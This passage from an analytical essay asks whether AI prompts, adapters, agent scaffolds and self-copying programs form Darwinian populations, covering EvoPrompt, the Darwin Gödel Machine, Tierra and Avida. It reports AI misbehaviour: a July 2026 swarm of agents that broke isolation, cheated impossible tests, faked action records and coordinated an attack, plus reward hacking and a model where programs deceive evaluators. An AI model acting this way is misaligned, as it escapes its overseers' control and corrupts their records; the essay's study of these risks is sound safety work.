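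*On the incongruence of genotype-phenotype and fitness landscapes* shows that when selection favors an intermediate value of a trait, the fitness landscape can have more or fewer peaks than the trait's landscape. For example, suppose a model's answers average 200 words and each of two changes would add 100. If users want the longest answers, there is one peak, with both changes. If they want 300 words, there are two peaks, each with only one of the changes, because adding the other would lower fitness.

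### Does gradient descent show that C is high?

Gradient descent improves models through an enormous number of small steps, but that doesn't mean AI must have a smooth fitness landscape. At each step, gradient descent calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in every weight and moves all the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Its success shows that the training-loss landscape has long downhill paths, though a population of random variants might not be able to find them.

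Ronald Fisher's geometric model of adaptation, from 1930, explains the difficulty. Imagine an organism at distance D from an ideal design in a space with d dimensions. If d is large, the chance that a random mutation of length r brings the organism closer to the ideal is about

1 − Φ(r√d / 2D)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Very small mutations help almost half the time, but each achieves little. If a mutation is a fifth as long as the distance to the ideal, it helps 16% of the time with 100 dimensions and about once in 3.5 million times with 2,500.

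Blind search also gets much less information from each test. Kaya and Hashemi calculate how accurately random variants can estimate the gradient of a block of weights when the landscape is locally linear. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and 30 random directions, the squared error is about 560,000 times the squared length of the gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the gradient would take nearly 17 million directions per round.

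Evolution strategies can still fine-tune such models with 30 variants because they don't need an accurate estimate of every weight's effect. Hoy and colleagues point to evidence that only a few directions matter much during fine-tuning, so there are far fewer effective dimensions than weights. This supports a limited version of the objection, that after pre-training the loss landscape is often smooth enough for blind variation and scoring to make progress.

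Starting from random weights is much harder, and Gan and Isola's random search achieved almost nothing that way. Sarkar and colleagues did train a small language model from scratch with an evolution strategy, using up to 1,048,576 variants per round. Their model predicted text slightly better than a Transformer trained by a basic form of gradient descent, though the two models had different designs. This method is still quite different from ordinary natural selection, because an evolution strategy combines information from all its variants into one new set of weights instead of letting the best variants have their own offspring.

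The objection is strongest inside a laboratory. If developers keep whichever candidate has the lowest loss and delete the rest, loss determines survival, and the smoothness of the loss landscape carries over to fitness. Once a model is released, its survival also depends on what users want and what rival models can do, and the training gradient doesn't measure either.

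## Prompts, adapters, agent scaffolds and code as evolving units

Whole models are expensive to make and test, which limits how many variants selection can act on. The parts around a model, such as prompts and adapters, are smaller and much cheaper. A 500-word prompt takes up about 3 kilobytes, and an adapter with 1.2 million two-byte values takes up 2.4 megabytes. A model with 100 billion two-byte weights takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 80,000 times as much as the adapter. Developers can therefore make many variants of these parts, test them within minutes or hours, and copy the best.

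This suggests that the parts may be better Darwinian individuals than the models that use them. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard adapters, fine-tuned models and merged models as a kind of genetic material, and Rana and Singh extend the idea to prompts, memories, tools and code. The table gives rough placements for parts that work with one fixed model. A skill is a saved procedure, often a short program, that an agent can reuse.

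| | Prompt | Adapter | Agent scaffold | Skill or other program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity | Exact if software copies it, lower if a model rewrites it | Exact if software copies it | High: most of the code survives each edit | Exact if software copies it |
| V, variation | High: a model can write endless versions | Intermediate: useful variants usually need training | High: any tool or step can change | High: a model can write many versions |
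| C, continuity | Intermediate: one missing word can reverse the meaning | Fairly high near a working adapter | Intermediate: some edits disable the agent | Low for random edits, higher for a model's edits |
| S, own character | Intermediate: short tests reward luck | Low to intermediate: other components decide when to use it | Intermediate: much depends on the model inside | Fairly high where tests check what it does |
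| α, competition | High when a product has room for one prompt | High when places are limited | Intermediate: agents compete for tests and users | Low: an agent can keep many skills |

### How evolutionary prompt search works

EvoPrompt, a method from 2023, applied standard evolutionary algorithms to prompts. The textbook chapter *Synergies with Generative AI* describes its steps:

1. People write some initial prompts and collect questions with known answers.
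2. A program gives each prompt to a language model and scores the model's answers.
3. The program picks two parent prompts, favouring those with high scores.
4. A language model combines the parents and then rewrites the result.
5. The program scores the new prompt, keeps the best prompts and returns to step 3.

In the chapter's example, both parent prompts are instructions for a model to judge whether a text is positive or negative. The second also includes a list of permitted labels and an instruction to return nothing else. The offspring has the list but not that instruction, although nobody decided to remove it. Inheritance through rewriting is therefore less faithful than copying a text file.

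With GPT-3.5, EvoPrompt improved results on all 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult test problems. The average gain was 2.5% with a genetic algorithm, with a maximum of 15%. A related method, differential evolution, produced an average gain of 3.5% and a maximum of 25%. EvoPrompt refined the prompts on a subset of the test questions, so the gains might be smaller on other kinds of question.

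In Promptbreeder, also from 2023, the source of variation evolves too. Each member of the population pairs a task prompt with a mutation prompt, which tells a language model how to rewrite the task prompt. One mutation prompt is "Change this instruction to make it more fun". The program compares two members and replaces the worse one with a mutated copy of the better one, so each time one member reproduces, another is removed. A mutation prompt that tends to produce good task prompts can spread along with them. On a test of recognizing hate speech, the evolved prompts reached 89% accuracy, compared with 80% for a prompt designed by people.

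The word "random" can be misleading in such systems. The random mutation step in *GAAPO*, another genetic method, picks at random from eight kinds of change, such as adding a constraint, assigning an expert role or breaking the task into parts. All eight are sensible ways to revise an instruction. GEPA, a method from 2025, relies even less on chance, because a language model reads records of failed attempts and rewrites the prompt to address the failures.

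People can read an evolved prompt and see what the search produced. *Automated scoring of adult ego development from sentence completions* evolved prompts to find features of people's writing that predict their stage of psychological development. The researchers chose a genetic algorithm partly because they wanted features that psychologists could interpret.

Short tests are fast, but their results depend more on luck. Suppose 20 prompts would each lead to correct answers half the time in the long run. If each is tested on its own set of 50 questions, the top score will typically be about 63%, and a developer who keeps that prompt will gain nothing. With 1,000 questions each, the top score will be about 53%. Generating more variants makes the problem worse, since the best of 100 equal prompts will typically score higher than the best of 20. Being able to generate variants easily therefore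 helps selection only if the tests are long enough to tell good prompts from lucky ones.

### An experiment with evolving adapters

Developers can produce new adapters by training them, adding noise to old ones or merging several. *MergeRepair* merged adapters for programming tasks and found that the merged versions had some ability to repair faulty programs. The choice of merging method made little difference. Developers can thus recombine adapters fairly easily, but these results don't show whether a population of adapters improves under selection.

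*Decomposing Evolutionary Mixture-of-LoRA Architectures* (Kumaresan, 2026) tested this with 16 adapters that shared one small language model of about 150 million weights. A component called a router chose four adapters to use at a time. Gradient descent trained the adapters for 25,000 steps, while the model's own weights stayed fixed.

In the evolutionary version, a program regularly scored the adapters on text they had not trained on and deleted weak ones. It blended 20% of each deleted adapter into its nearest neighbour. It then filled the vacant place with a mutated copy of a successful adapter 70% of the time and a new random adapter the other 30%.

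Kumaresan ran systems with and without these deaths and births, using two different routers. The table shows each system's average perplexity over three runs. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| | No deaths or births | Deaths and births |
|---|---|---|
| Original router | 13.34 | 13.73 |
| New router | 12.77 | 13.14 |

The evolutionary cycle raised perplexity by about 3% with either router. The systems with the new router also scored the adapters separately on each subject, but this made almost no difference in a further comparison. The new router therefore accounted for the whole improvement over the original system.

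The original router used the same four adapters for biology, computer code, science and general text, leaving the other 12 idle. It divided a fixed total among the adapters, so raising one adapter's share lowered the others'. The new router gave each adapter an independent rating with a guaranteed minimum. It also received richer information about the text, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two changes. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker competition, which would suggest that a higher α doesn't always help.

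New variants were also often lost early. In one run, nine of the 22 deleted adapters had existed for only about 1,000 training steps. New adapters competed against adapters with many times as much training, and often failed the first check. All 22 deleted adapters scored either 0 or −1/64, which suggests that the test could barely rank the weakest adapters. Kumaresan doubts that the scoring was at fault, and the experiment does not identify which part of the cycle caused the harm.

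In a separate artificial task, evolutionary search was much better at finding useful existing adapters than at building them. When the adapters already specialized in the right subjects, it helped a router choose among them, closing 56% of the gap between random and ideal routing. Gradient descent closed only 0.2%, because it received no information about adapters that the router had left out. But when the evolutionary search also had to change the adapters, it made almost no progress from random starting values and made partly trained systems worse.

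This is one researcher's study of a small model, with three runs of each system. The harm from the evolutionary cycle was barely statistically significant in one comparison (p = 0.047) and not significant in the other (p = 0.074). Kumaresan also withdrew a conclusion about inheritance from an earlier draft after finding an averaging error. A better design might still work, but the results are a reason not to assume that births, deaths, mutation and inheritance will always improve a population.

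### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Evolving an agent's code has worked better. Researchers had already used language models to propose changes to programs, a method called Evolution through Large Models (described in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, 2026). In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) went further by having each agent rewrite its own code.

The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes its own code only after proving that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are impractical for real AI systems, so Zhang and colleagues tested each change instead. They began with a single coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The model's weights stayed fixed while the scaffold evolved, including its tools, prompts and way of working.

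Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. High-scoring agents have a better chance, but the chance falls as an agent's number of working offspring rises.
2. The parent examines records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code. The result is a new agent.
3. The new agent attempts ten programming tasks, to check that it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. In one of the two experiments, the most successful agents attempted a further 140.
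4. The archive keeps every new agent that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds for each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, compared with 20.0% for the original. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the best agent solved 30.7%, compared with 14.2% for the original. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks, producing roughly one new agent every four hours.

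The Polyglot result also shows that a short test can exaggerate improvement. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the best agent scored 38.0%, more than seven points above its score on the full benchmark. The original agent did about equally well on both, so the 50 tasks were probably not easier. Some of the apparent improvement must have been luck or a close fit to those tasks.

Most of the improvement was still real. Polyglot played no part in selecting the agent that evolved on SWE-bench, yet that agent scored 28.9% on it, almost as high as the agent that evolved on Polyglot. The benefit was smaller in the other direction, where the Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench.

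Two comparisons help explain the gains. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, so improvements in the offspring could not help them modify themselves, and progress soon slowed. In the other, there was no archive and each round started from the latest working agent, so a bad change held back everything that followed. The full system did better than both, which is good evidence that it benefited from building on earlier changes and from having several lines of descent.

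The archive also helped the population cross dips in the fitness landscape. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, an offspring scored worse than its parent but had descendants that outperformed all their predecessors. A system that kept only the current best agent would have discarded those lower-scoring offspring.

The rule for choosing parents protects variation but weakens selection. In a simplified version, an agent's chance of being chosen is proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of offspring. An agent that scores 50% and has four offspring then has the same chance as one that scores 10% and has none. This stops one early success from taking over the population, but it also makes reproduction follow quality less closely than it could. Animals in nature face no general penalty of this kind for having had offspring.

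The system comes closer to a paradigm case than the prompt and adapter experiments, because useful changes accumulated over several generations. One change let the editing tool replace a specific piece of text instead of the whole file. Other changes let the agent make several attempts and ask a model to pick the best. A language model proposed these features, so selection mainly helps explain how they came together in one agent.

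Later systems change how agents evolve. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which evaluates an agent by the promise of its whole lineage. This makes sense if a mediocre agent can have excellent descendants. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, agents could not change how the program chose parents or maintained the archive. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, the newer Hyperagents system also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable.

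### Scaffolds that change while they work

An agent can also revise its scaffold, or "harness", without producing a separate offspring. In *Continual Harness*, Karten describes a system that does this during a single run. The agent can edit four things: its prompt, a memory of facts and guesses, a collection of skills, and instructions for assistants that handle smaller tasks. At intervals, the system uses a separate model call to review the record of the run and revise all four. The agent then continues from where it left off.

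The developers first tested Continual Harness on Pokémon games and then on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, whose rules an agent has to discover by playing. Continual Harness scored 20.5% on ARC-AGI-3 and cost $774, while Hermes, another scaffold using the same Gemini model, scored 8.3% and cost $5,674. Continual Harness completed slightly fewer levels, 64 against 70, but needed far fewer actions for each. The comparison isn't exact, because each scaffold played each game once and Continual Harness had stricter limits on when to stop.

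Continual Harness and Hermes illustrate why heredity matters. Saved skills produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes also often wrote useful programs, but only 0.07% of its tool calls saved a skill or memory, so it kept writing similar programs.

Reusing a skill does not reproduce it, because a skill has offspring only if the agent copies or modifies it. When Continual Harness replaces a prompt with a revised one, the old prompt can no longer compete. Within a run, the system is therefore more like a learning animal than an evolving population. Meta-Harness is somewhat closer to a population because, as *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) describes it, it keeps a growing archive of files while a coding agent proposes new versions.

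In some systems, skills can outlast a run. In *Prime Agent* (2026), an agent can mark prompt notes, memories and skills for use in later sessions. The software keeps earlier versions and the reason for each change, so developers can trace an entry's history and restore an old version. Developers can also use records of the agent's work to train later models. A useful behavior might then pass from a scaffold into a model's weights, although the retrained model could reconstruct it imperfectly.

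Repeated updates can damage an agent's existing skills. If each update has a 3% chance of breaking a particular skill, that skill has only about a 40% chance of surviving 30 updates. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) evaluates a proposed update before adopting it, partly to check whether the agent keeps its earlier abilities. This adds a selection step, but the choice is usually between making a change and making none, so there is far less variation than in a large population.

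### Copying outside the laboratory

Skills and instruction files are ordinary text and code, so developers can publish them for others to copy and edit. Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* quotes Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's argument that such sharing looks more like ecology than animal husbandry. Agent templates are easy to copy and modify, and many users, hobbyists and competitors influence which ones succeed.

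This is a plausible case of variation, inheritance and unequal copying. To show that it builds better skills, researchers would need to know which version each person copied, what they changed, and whether the changed versions spread because they worked better or, as can happen with models, because of a well-known name or a high place in a list. The argument that skills are easy to copy does not show why some versions spread more than others.

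Some texts seem to spread a chatbot's persona. Adele Lopez described them in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, a 2025 LessWrong essay. She had read posts, mainly on Reddit, by people who had formed intense relationships with chatbots that spoke in mystical terms and claimed to be conscious. Some users posted texts their chatbots had written. Lopez called some of these texts "seeds" because another user could paste them into a chatbot to bring out a similar persona.

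If a persona influences a user to post a text, and the text then influences another conversation, the text is a scaffolded reproducer much like a meme, except that both a person and a model help copy it. A version that made people more eager to share it could become more common even if nobody intended this.

Lopez's examples are reasonable evidence that people share such texts. They are much weaker evidence of cumulative selection, since we can't tell from a collection of public posts how many texts failed to spread or how often a pasted text changed a chatbot's behaviour. The personas may also resemble one another because many people have similar conversations with the same model and it produces similar characters, with no text passing between them. This would be attraction, as with "day-ta", rather than selection.

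An experiment could separate these explanations by giving some fresh chatbots a supposed seed and others a mystical text of similar length. If the seed produced the persona more often, researchers could check whether successive versions kept its distinctive features and whether people copied the more effective versions more often. Without such evidence, persona-spreading texts are a possible case of selection among prompts, and probably a marginal one.

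### Breeders, hosts and risk

Boudry objects to treating the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards evolution in the wild. He compares the process to breeding corn, because human researchers chose the benchmarks and success on them largely determined which agents had offspring. He gives a similar answer to the argument about shared agent templates. He argues that having many selectors doesn't make selection blind, since thousands of people with different aims bred dogs and medieval crops, often without any conscious plan.

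This is a good objection to the claim that these agents have already escaped human selection. It is a weaker objection to calling them a Darwinian population, since selection by breeders is still selection. Human control matters more for which traits spread. It also limits how far the process can go, because once agents can solve every programming task in a fixed set, their scores on those tasks leave little difference to select on. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents.

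Persona-spreading texts are harder to fit into Boudry's division. Users choose to post them, but may not choose them for their ability to spread. Breeders can also select traits unconsciously, so this doesn't settle where the texts belong. But the less people understand what they are selecting, the less their intentions explain the result.

A second difficulty is that parts depend on the model that hosts them. Zhang and colleagues put their original and evolved scaffolds around different models and tested them on SWE-bench:

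| Model | Original scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved scaffold helped all three models, but added 40.5 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and only 10 with o3-mini. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) similarly reports that when Google's Gemini models played Pokémon, changing the model within the same scaffold strongly affected performance.

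Kumaresan's adapters were even more dependent on their host. When he moved them to earlier versions of the same model, the variance in their performance fell to about 15% of its previous level, so the differences that selection could have acted on in the original host mostly disappeared. The adapters had no clear effect in two thirds of the tests, though none made an earlier version noticeably worse.

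Host dependence lowers S without ruling out selection. A gene's effect also depends on the other genes around it, but the gene can spread if its average effect is good enough. In a market where 80% of agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20% used o3-mini, the evolved scaffold would add an average of 34.4 points. With the shares reversed, it would add 16.1 and still be worth copying. Host dependence is a greater problem for parts that work well with only one model, because users may replace that model within months.

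A single part may also be the wrong unit for judging risk. A prompt does nothing until a model processes it, and an excellent file-editing tool is harmless in most settings. Rana and Singh therefore propose asking whether the whole agent system can create new instances, keep changes, produce variation, face selection and act on its surroundings through browsers, cloud services or other tools. A prompt archive in a sealed test environment could score highly on heredity and variation but have almost no way to affect the outside world.

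Examining only the model would also be a mistake. In Zhang and colleagues' study, all the changes that raised the SWE-bench score from 20% to 50% were in the scaffold, so inspecting the model's weights would have revealed none of them. They warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety, repeated self-modification could amplify unwanted behaviour over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their agents, which ran in isolated environments under time limits.

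## Populations of agents that act, copy themselves or design successors

The prompts, adapters and coding agents in the previous section reproduced only when a surrounding program copied or modified them. In the digital populations closest to the paradigm case, each member contains the instructions for copying itself. Biologists and physicists built these populations to study evolution, and their members are far simpler than any AI model.

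### Programs that evolve in Tierra and Avida

The ecologist Thomas Ray built the best-known early example, Tierra, in 1990. As he describes in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, he started with a single program of 80 instructions in a block of memory with room for about 60,000. The program finds its own beginning and end, calculates its length, reserves a free block of the same length and copies itself there one instruction at a time. The copy then runs separately.

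All the programs take turns using the processor, so one that copies itself in fewer steps can have more offspring. Once the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting programs from the front of a queue. It mostly deletes the oldest, but programs that make errors reach the front sooner. A program can write only in its own memory, though it can read and run its neighbours' instructions.

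New variants arise because the system sometimes flips a random bit. During copying, this happens about once per 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly 92% to 97% of the ancestor's copies contain no copying error. Ray's system also flips bits elsewhere in memory at a lower rate and carries out some instructions slightly wrongly.

Random changes nearly always break ordinary machine code, so Ray designed a more forgiving language for Tierra. It has 32 instructions, while a processor with 32-bit instructions has over four billion possible ones. Ordinary code also jumps to an exact numerical address, whereas a Tierran program searches nearby for a matching pattern, much as a molecule binds to another with a complementary shape.

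The first parasites arose from a single mutation. A flipped bit turned a label in the middle of a program into the label that marks its end, so the program miscalculated its length and copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring lacked the copying procedure but could run a neighbour's. Programs of 79 instructions later evolved some resistance, but a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that could still exploit them. Other programs, which Ray calls hyper-parasites, took over the processor of any parasite that ran their code and used it to copy themselves. After the hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct, smaller versions of them evolved that could reproduce only beside similar programs. Cheats of 27 instructions then evolved that exploited these cooperating programs.

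This is a remarkable result for about a billion executed instructions, but the first parasite is weak evidence that selection builds complex things, because it arose by losing a part. A program from a longer run is better evidence. Its ancestor's copying loop had six steps, two of which only checked whether copying was finished and jumped back to the start. The descendant repeated the other four steps three times before each check, so copying three instructions took 14 steps instead of 18. Programmers call this unrolling the loop. Ray did not examine the run in detail, so the intermediate stages are unknown.

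*Digital Evolution* quotes the physicist Christoph Adami as calling Tierra "a proof of concept". He wanted a system for controlled experiments, and in 1993 he created Avida with Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, they added a reward of extra processor time for programs that complete tasks, such as adding two numbers.

*The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* describes the usual setup. One program of 100 instructions starts on a grid with 3,600 places, and each offspring replaces whatever is in one of the eight places around its parent. Offspring have 0.85 mutations on average. If these occur at random, only about 43% of the ancestor's offspring have none. But only about 15 of the ancestor's instructions are essential for copying, so about 88% of its offspring inherit all of those unchanged.

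In 2003 the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues used Avida to study how an operation called EQU evolves. EQU compares two binary numbers and gives a 1 wherever their digits match, so 1100 and 1010 give 1001. *The artificial life lesson* recounts that EQU often evolved when programs also earned processor time for simpler operations from which it can be built, but never when EQU alone was rewarded. By choosing to reward the simpler operations, the researchers created a path of small improvements. This raised C, so selection could help explain the origin of a complex function.

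The table places the two systems on Godfrey-Smith's scales.

| | Tierra | Avida |
|---|---|---|
| H, fidelity | High: over 90% of the ancestor's copies have no copying error | Fairly high: mutations are common, but many miss the essential instructions |
| V, variation | High: one ancestor led to tens of thousands of self-copying types | High: most offspring differ from their parent |
| α, competition | High: programs share limited memory and processor time | High among neighbours: on a full grid, every birth removes a program |
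| C, continuity | Intermediate: many changes are survivable, but one flipped bit can nearly halve a program | Varies: much higher when simpler tasks earn rewards |
| S, own character | Fairly high: speed matters, but parasites need suitable neighbours | Fairly high: speed matters, but a neighbour's offspring can land on any program |
| B, bottleneck | Low: a copy is complete before it runs | Low: a copy is complete before it runs |
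| G, germ line | Low: no separate part is reserved for reproduction | Low: no separate part is reserved for reproduction |
| I, integration | High: copying requires several parts to work together | Intermediate: much of the ancestor does nothing |

*Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* adds that some mutations in Avida have no effect, most of the others slow or stop reproduction, and a few speed it up. The low scores for B and G matter less than they would for an animal, because bacteria also divide without a germ line or an embryo. Both systems come close to the paradigm case for simple reproducers, so being digital doesn't in itself prevent a population from doing so. But their designers had to provide an error-tolerant language, limited space and a way for programs to die.

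### A swarm with messages but no offspring

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another began exchanging messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual agents. METR relied heavily on AI agents to read this material and warns that they made mistakes.

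OpenAI had given each agent a test that involved exploiting a software flaw. Some of the tests were impossible, and agents looked for ways to cheat. They used a shared store of software packages as a message board, where they exchanged ideas, assigned one another work and planned the attack.

The agents were not a Darwinian population, although they were numerous and active. About 95% were instances of one research model and about 5% were instances of another, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched them in batches for its experiments, so an agent's success didn't lead to more agents like it. The agents had different tasks, budgets and messages to read, but they had no offspring that could inherit these differences.

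Their survival also had little to do with how well they were doing. Many stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, including the most important coordinators of the attack. METR thinks an outside process probably ended their runs. In an evolving population, S would be very low in such a case, as when lightning kills the fastest deer.

One exchange looked more like descent, but it was horizontal transmission. An agent called PHASEONE10841, which had started the main message board, sent its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer described it as "my predecessor" and went on to coordinate work by hundreds of agents. But the newcomer was already running when the notes arrived. If someone had deleted PHASEONE10841 beforehand, OpenAI's experiment would still have launched the newcomer, which would have known less. The exchange therefore resembles a prion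 reshaping an existing protein more than a parent having offspring.

The agents' habits are better candidates for reproduction than the agents themselves. On 9 July one agent created a mailbox, a separate place for messages to it, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent created one, apparently independently, because the main board had become crowded. Other agents posted to this second mailbox, and the practice began to spread. The first clear case of copying in METR's records came later, when an agent inspected another's mailbox, called it a "new convention" and made its own.

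A method of signing messages to prove who sent them also spread among the agents. At least 19 agents adopted it by the end of 13 July, and they sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents found the board and adopted the method too, so it outlasted some of its first users.

This is cultural transmission, but there is little sign of cumulative selection. Agents designed the signatures because one of them had accidentally impersonated another. They also shared increasingly sophisticated ways to fake the records of their actions, which they improved mostly through reasoning and experiment. At least 96 of METR's transcripts contain faked entries.

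The message boards themselves suggest attraction. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July. Two days later, agents created two more about five hours apart, and the founder of the later board didn't know about the other new one. When nearly all the agents run the same model and face similar problems, they are likely to reach similar solutions without copying one another.

Some agents also risked failing their own tests to gain information for the others. This resembles the self-sacrifice of worker ants but needs a different explanation, because the agents did not belong to colonies that reproduced. One researcher told METR that training to collaborate with other agents might explain why these agents followed one another's requests.

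Training a new model on the agents' records could still pass on some of their habits, but METR did not investigate whether the research model might contribute to other models this way.

### Why copying alone is not evolution

An agent that copies itself would at least have offspring. Researchers have shown in laboratory conditions that some AI agents can copy themselves. The UK government's AI Security Institute evaluates models on tasks involved in self-copying, but cautions that success in these simplified tests doesn't mean a model could copy itself in real conditions.

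The caveat matters because a small difference in reliability can decide whether a lineage grows. Suppose copying takes five steps, and an agent tries three times before someone shuts it down. If each step succeeds 80% of the time, an attempt succeeds about 33% of the time and the agent leaves an average of 0.98 copies, so the lineage will eventually die out. If each step succeeds 85% of the time, the average is 1.33 and the lineage will tend to grow. Real defences could reduce the average to below one, even for a model that does well in tests.

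A lineage of agents can grow without evolving. Exact copies have no heritable differences for selection to act on. Some may spread faster because they reach computers with more spare capacity, but their offspring gain no new ability as a result.

Computer viruses also copy themselves without evolving, since random changes nearly always break their code. Ray confined his evolving programs to a simulated computer partly because they could be hard to eradicate outside it.

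An AI agent might avoid the obstacle that holds back computer viruses, since a language model can edit code without breaking it. If each copy revised its tools, kept the revisions when it copied itself and spread faster because of them, all three of Lewontin's conditions would hold. But copies that depended on a company's model would stop working if the company withdrew access. An agent that carried its own weights would not depend on the company, but it would have to move a much larger file and find chips that could run it.

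### A theory of AIs that design their successors

A system could also produce something new instead of copying itself. This raises V but may lower H so much that a successor has little in common with its parent. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks whether fitness would still increase.

In the simplest biological case, where offspring are exact copies of their parents, average fitness must rise each generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. For example, if half of a population leaves one offspring each and half leaves three, the average is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average rises by 1/2, to 2.5.

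Mutation removes this guarantee. A population can do better on a low, broad fitness peak than on a high, narrow one, because mutants stay near the top of the broad one. Biologists call this survival of the flattest. For a peak of height f_max in two dimensions, Harris's formula gives the long-run growth per generation as

λ = 2f_max / (2 + ν + √(ν² + 4ν))

where ν is the square of the typical mutation's size divided by the width of the peak. If a peak has height 2 but mutations are as large as it is wide, ν is 1 and λ is about 0.76. If another has height 1 but mutations are only a tenth of its width, ν is 0.01 and λ is about 0.90. The lower peak wins.

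Biological mutations can often reverse earlier ones. Harris assumes that self-designing AIs instead move outward along the branches of an infinite tree and never return to an earlier design. Each point on the tree is a program. Humans decide how much computing power to give its descendants, which determines its fitness, but they don't choose what it designs. The amount of program n in the next generation is

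y_n(t + 1) = Σ_m Q_nm f_m y_m(t)

where y_m(t) is the present amount of program m, f_m is its fitness, and Q_nm is the chance that it designs n.

Long-run success depends on what Harris calls a program's lineage exponent:

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s), as s grows without limit

Z_n(s) is the total amount of descendants that one unit of program n has after s generations. The exponent is therefore the average growth factor per generation of program n's lineage over the long run, if that average converges.

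Suppose program A has fitness 3 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 but all its descendants have fitness 2. After one generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. After ten, A's lineage still has size 3, while B's has size 512. A's early advantage doesn't last because its lineage exponent is 1 and B's is 2.

A descendant cannot have a higher lineage exponent than its ancestor, because the ancestor's lineage already includes everything the descendant will produce. Over time, lineages with lower exponents than the original program's shrink to a negligible share of the population. The Huxley-Gödel Machine applies a related idea to coding agents, although nobody can observe a lineage's infinite future.

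None of this makes fitness rise. If every program designs exactly one successor and each is worse than the last, average fitness falls every generation. In the Price equation, the selection term is then zero because every program has the same number of successors, and the term for change between parent and offspring is always negative.

Harris then shows that if every program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself, the population's long-run growth factor is at least η times the highest fitness that reachable programs approach. This guarantee is weak, because if η is 10% and that highest fitness is 10, the guaranteed factor is only 1. Average fitness can also keep fluctuating.

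A stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces further copies of itself. If this condition holds and fitness has an upper limit, the population eventually consists almost entirely of programs with fitness close to that limit.

This happens because locked copies preserve good designs, while unlocked programs keep losing part of their output to locked copies. Suppose the maximum fitness is 2 and η is 5%. Even the fittest unlocked programs can pass on at most 95% of their output to other unlocked programs, so their unlocked descendants can grow in number by a factor of at most 1.9 per generation. Locked copies with a fitness of 1.95 grow faster.

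This can still take a long time. Only locked programs with fitness above 1.92 can grow by more than a factor of 1.92 per generation. Over 200 generations, the locked copy with fitness 1.95 would grow only about 22-fold relative to a rival growing at 1.92. Harris's result concerns the eventual outcome, and developers may change the rules long before that outcome is reached.

Locking also stops almost the whole population from designing anything new. Locked programs have perfect heredity, but only the shrinking unlocked share can produce new designs. Locking ensures high fitness, but it comes close to turning most of the population into files that people copy at different rates. The Darwin Gödel Machine was less rigid because it kept old agents in an archive but let them continue to produce new variants.

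If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not guarantee a good population. One exceptionally fit program can outgrow all the earlier locked copies and then produce many useless offspring. Useless programs can repeatedly make up a large share of the population even while average fitness keeps reaching new highs.

High fitness may also differ from usefulness to people. In another version of the model, fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its skill at deceiving human evaluators. A program that scores 4 for capability and 2 for deception receives more resources than an honest one that scores 5 for capability. If fitness is bounded, η-locking holds and the two traits evolve independently, both traits approach their maximum. But if deception takes effort away from useful work, it may be impossible for any program to reach both maxima.

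Harris suggests that allocating resources by automated tests could remove the pressure to deceive human evaluators, but acknowledges that programs could still exploit the tests. *The artificial life lesson* gives an example from GenProg, which uses evolutionary search to repair software. A test checked whether a program's output was in sorted order, so selection favoured a useless program that returned an empty list, even though there was no human judge to deceive.

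The model also leaves out much of what makes AI populations unusual. Its programs cannot communicate, merge, reuse parts of earlier designs or adjust their strategy to what others are doing. Harris acknowledges these simplifications, which make the mathematics manageable by giving every program a single parent. But merged models have at least two parents, and the agents in July changed one another's behaviour through messages.

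## What follows if AI is only marginally Darwinian

In animals, natural selection has often produced aggression, deceit and a strong drive to survive. If AI were a paradigm Darwinian population, this would be some reason to expect the same of AI systems. Since most AI populations fall short of the paradigm case, one can draw a more reassuring conclusion in four steps:

1. Natural selection builds selfish and dominant traits only if it is cumulative and blind, meaning that nobody with foresight chooses what survives.
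2. Selection of this kind requires a population close to the paradigm case.
3. AI development is not close to the paradigm case.
4. Natural selection therefore gives no reason to expect selfish and dominant AI.

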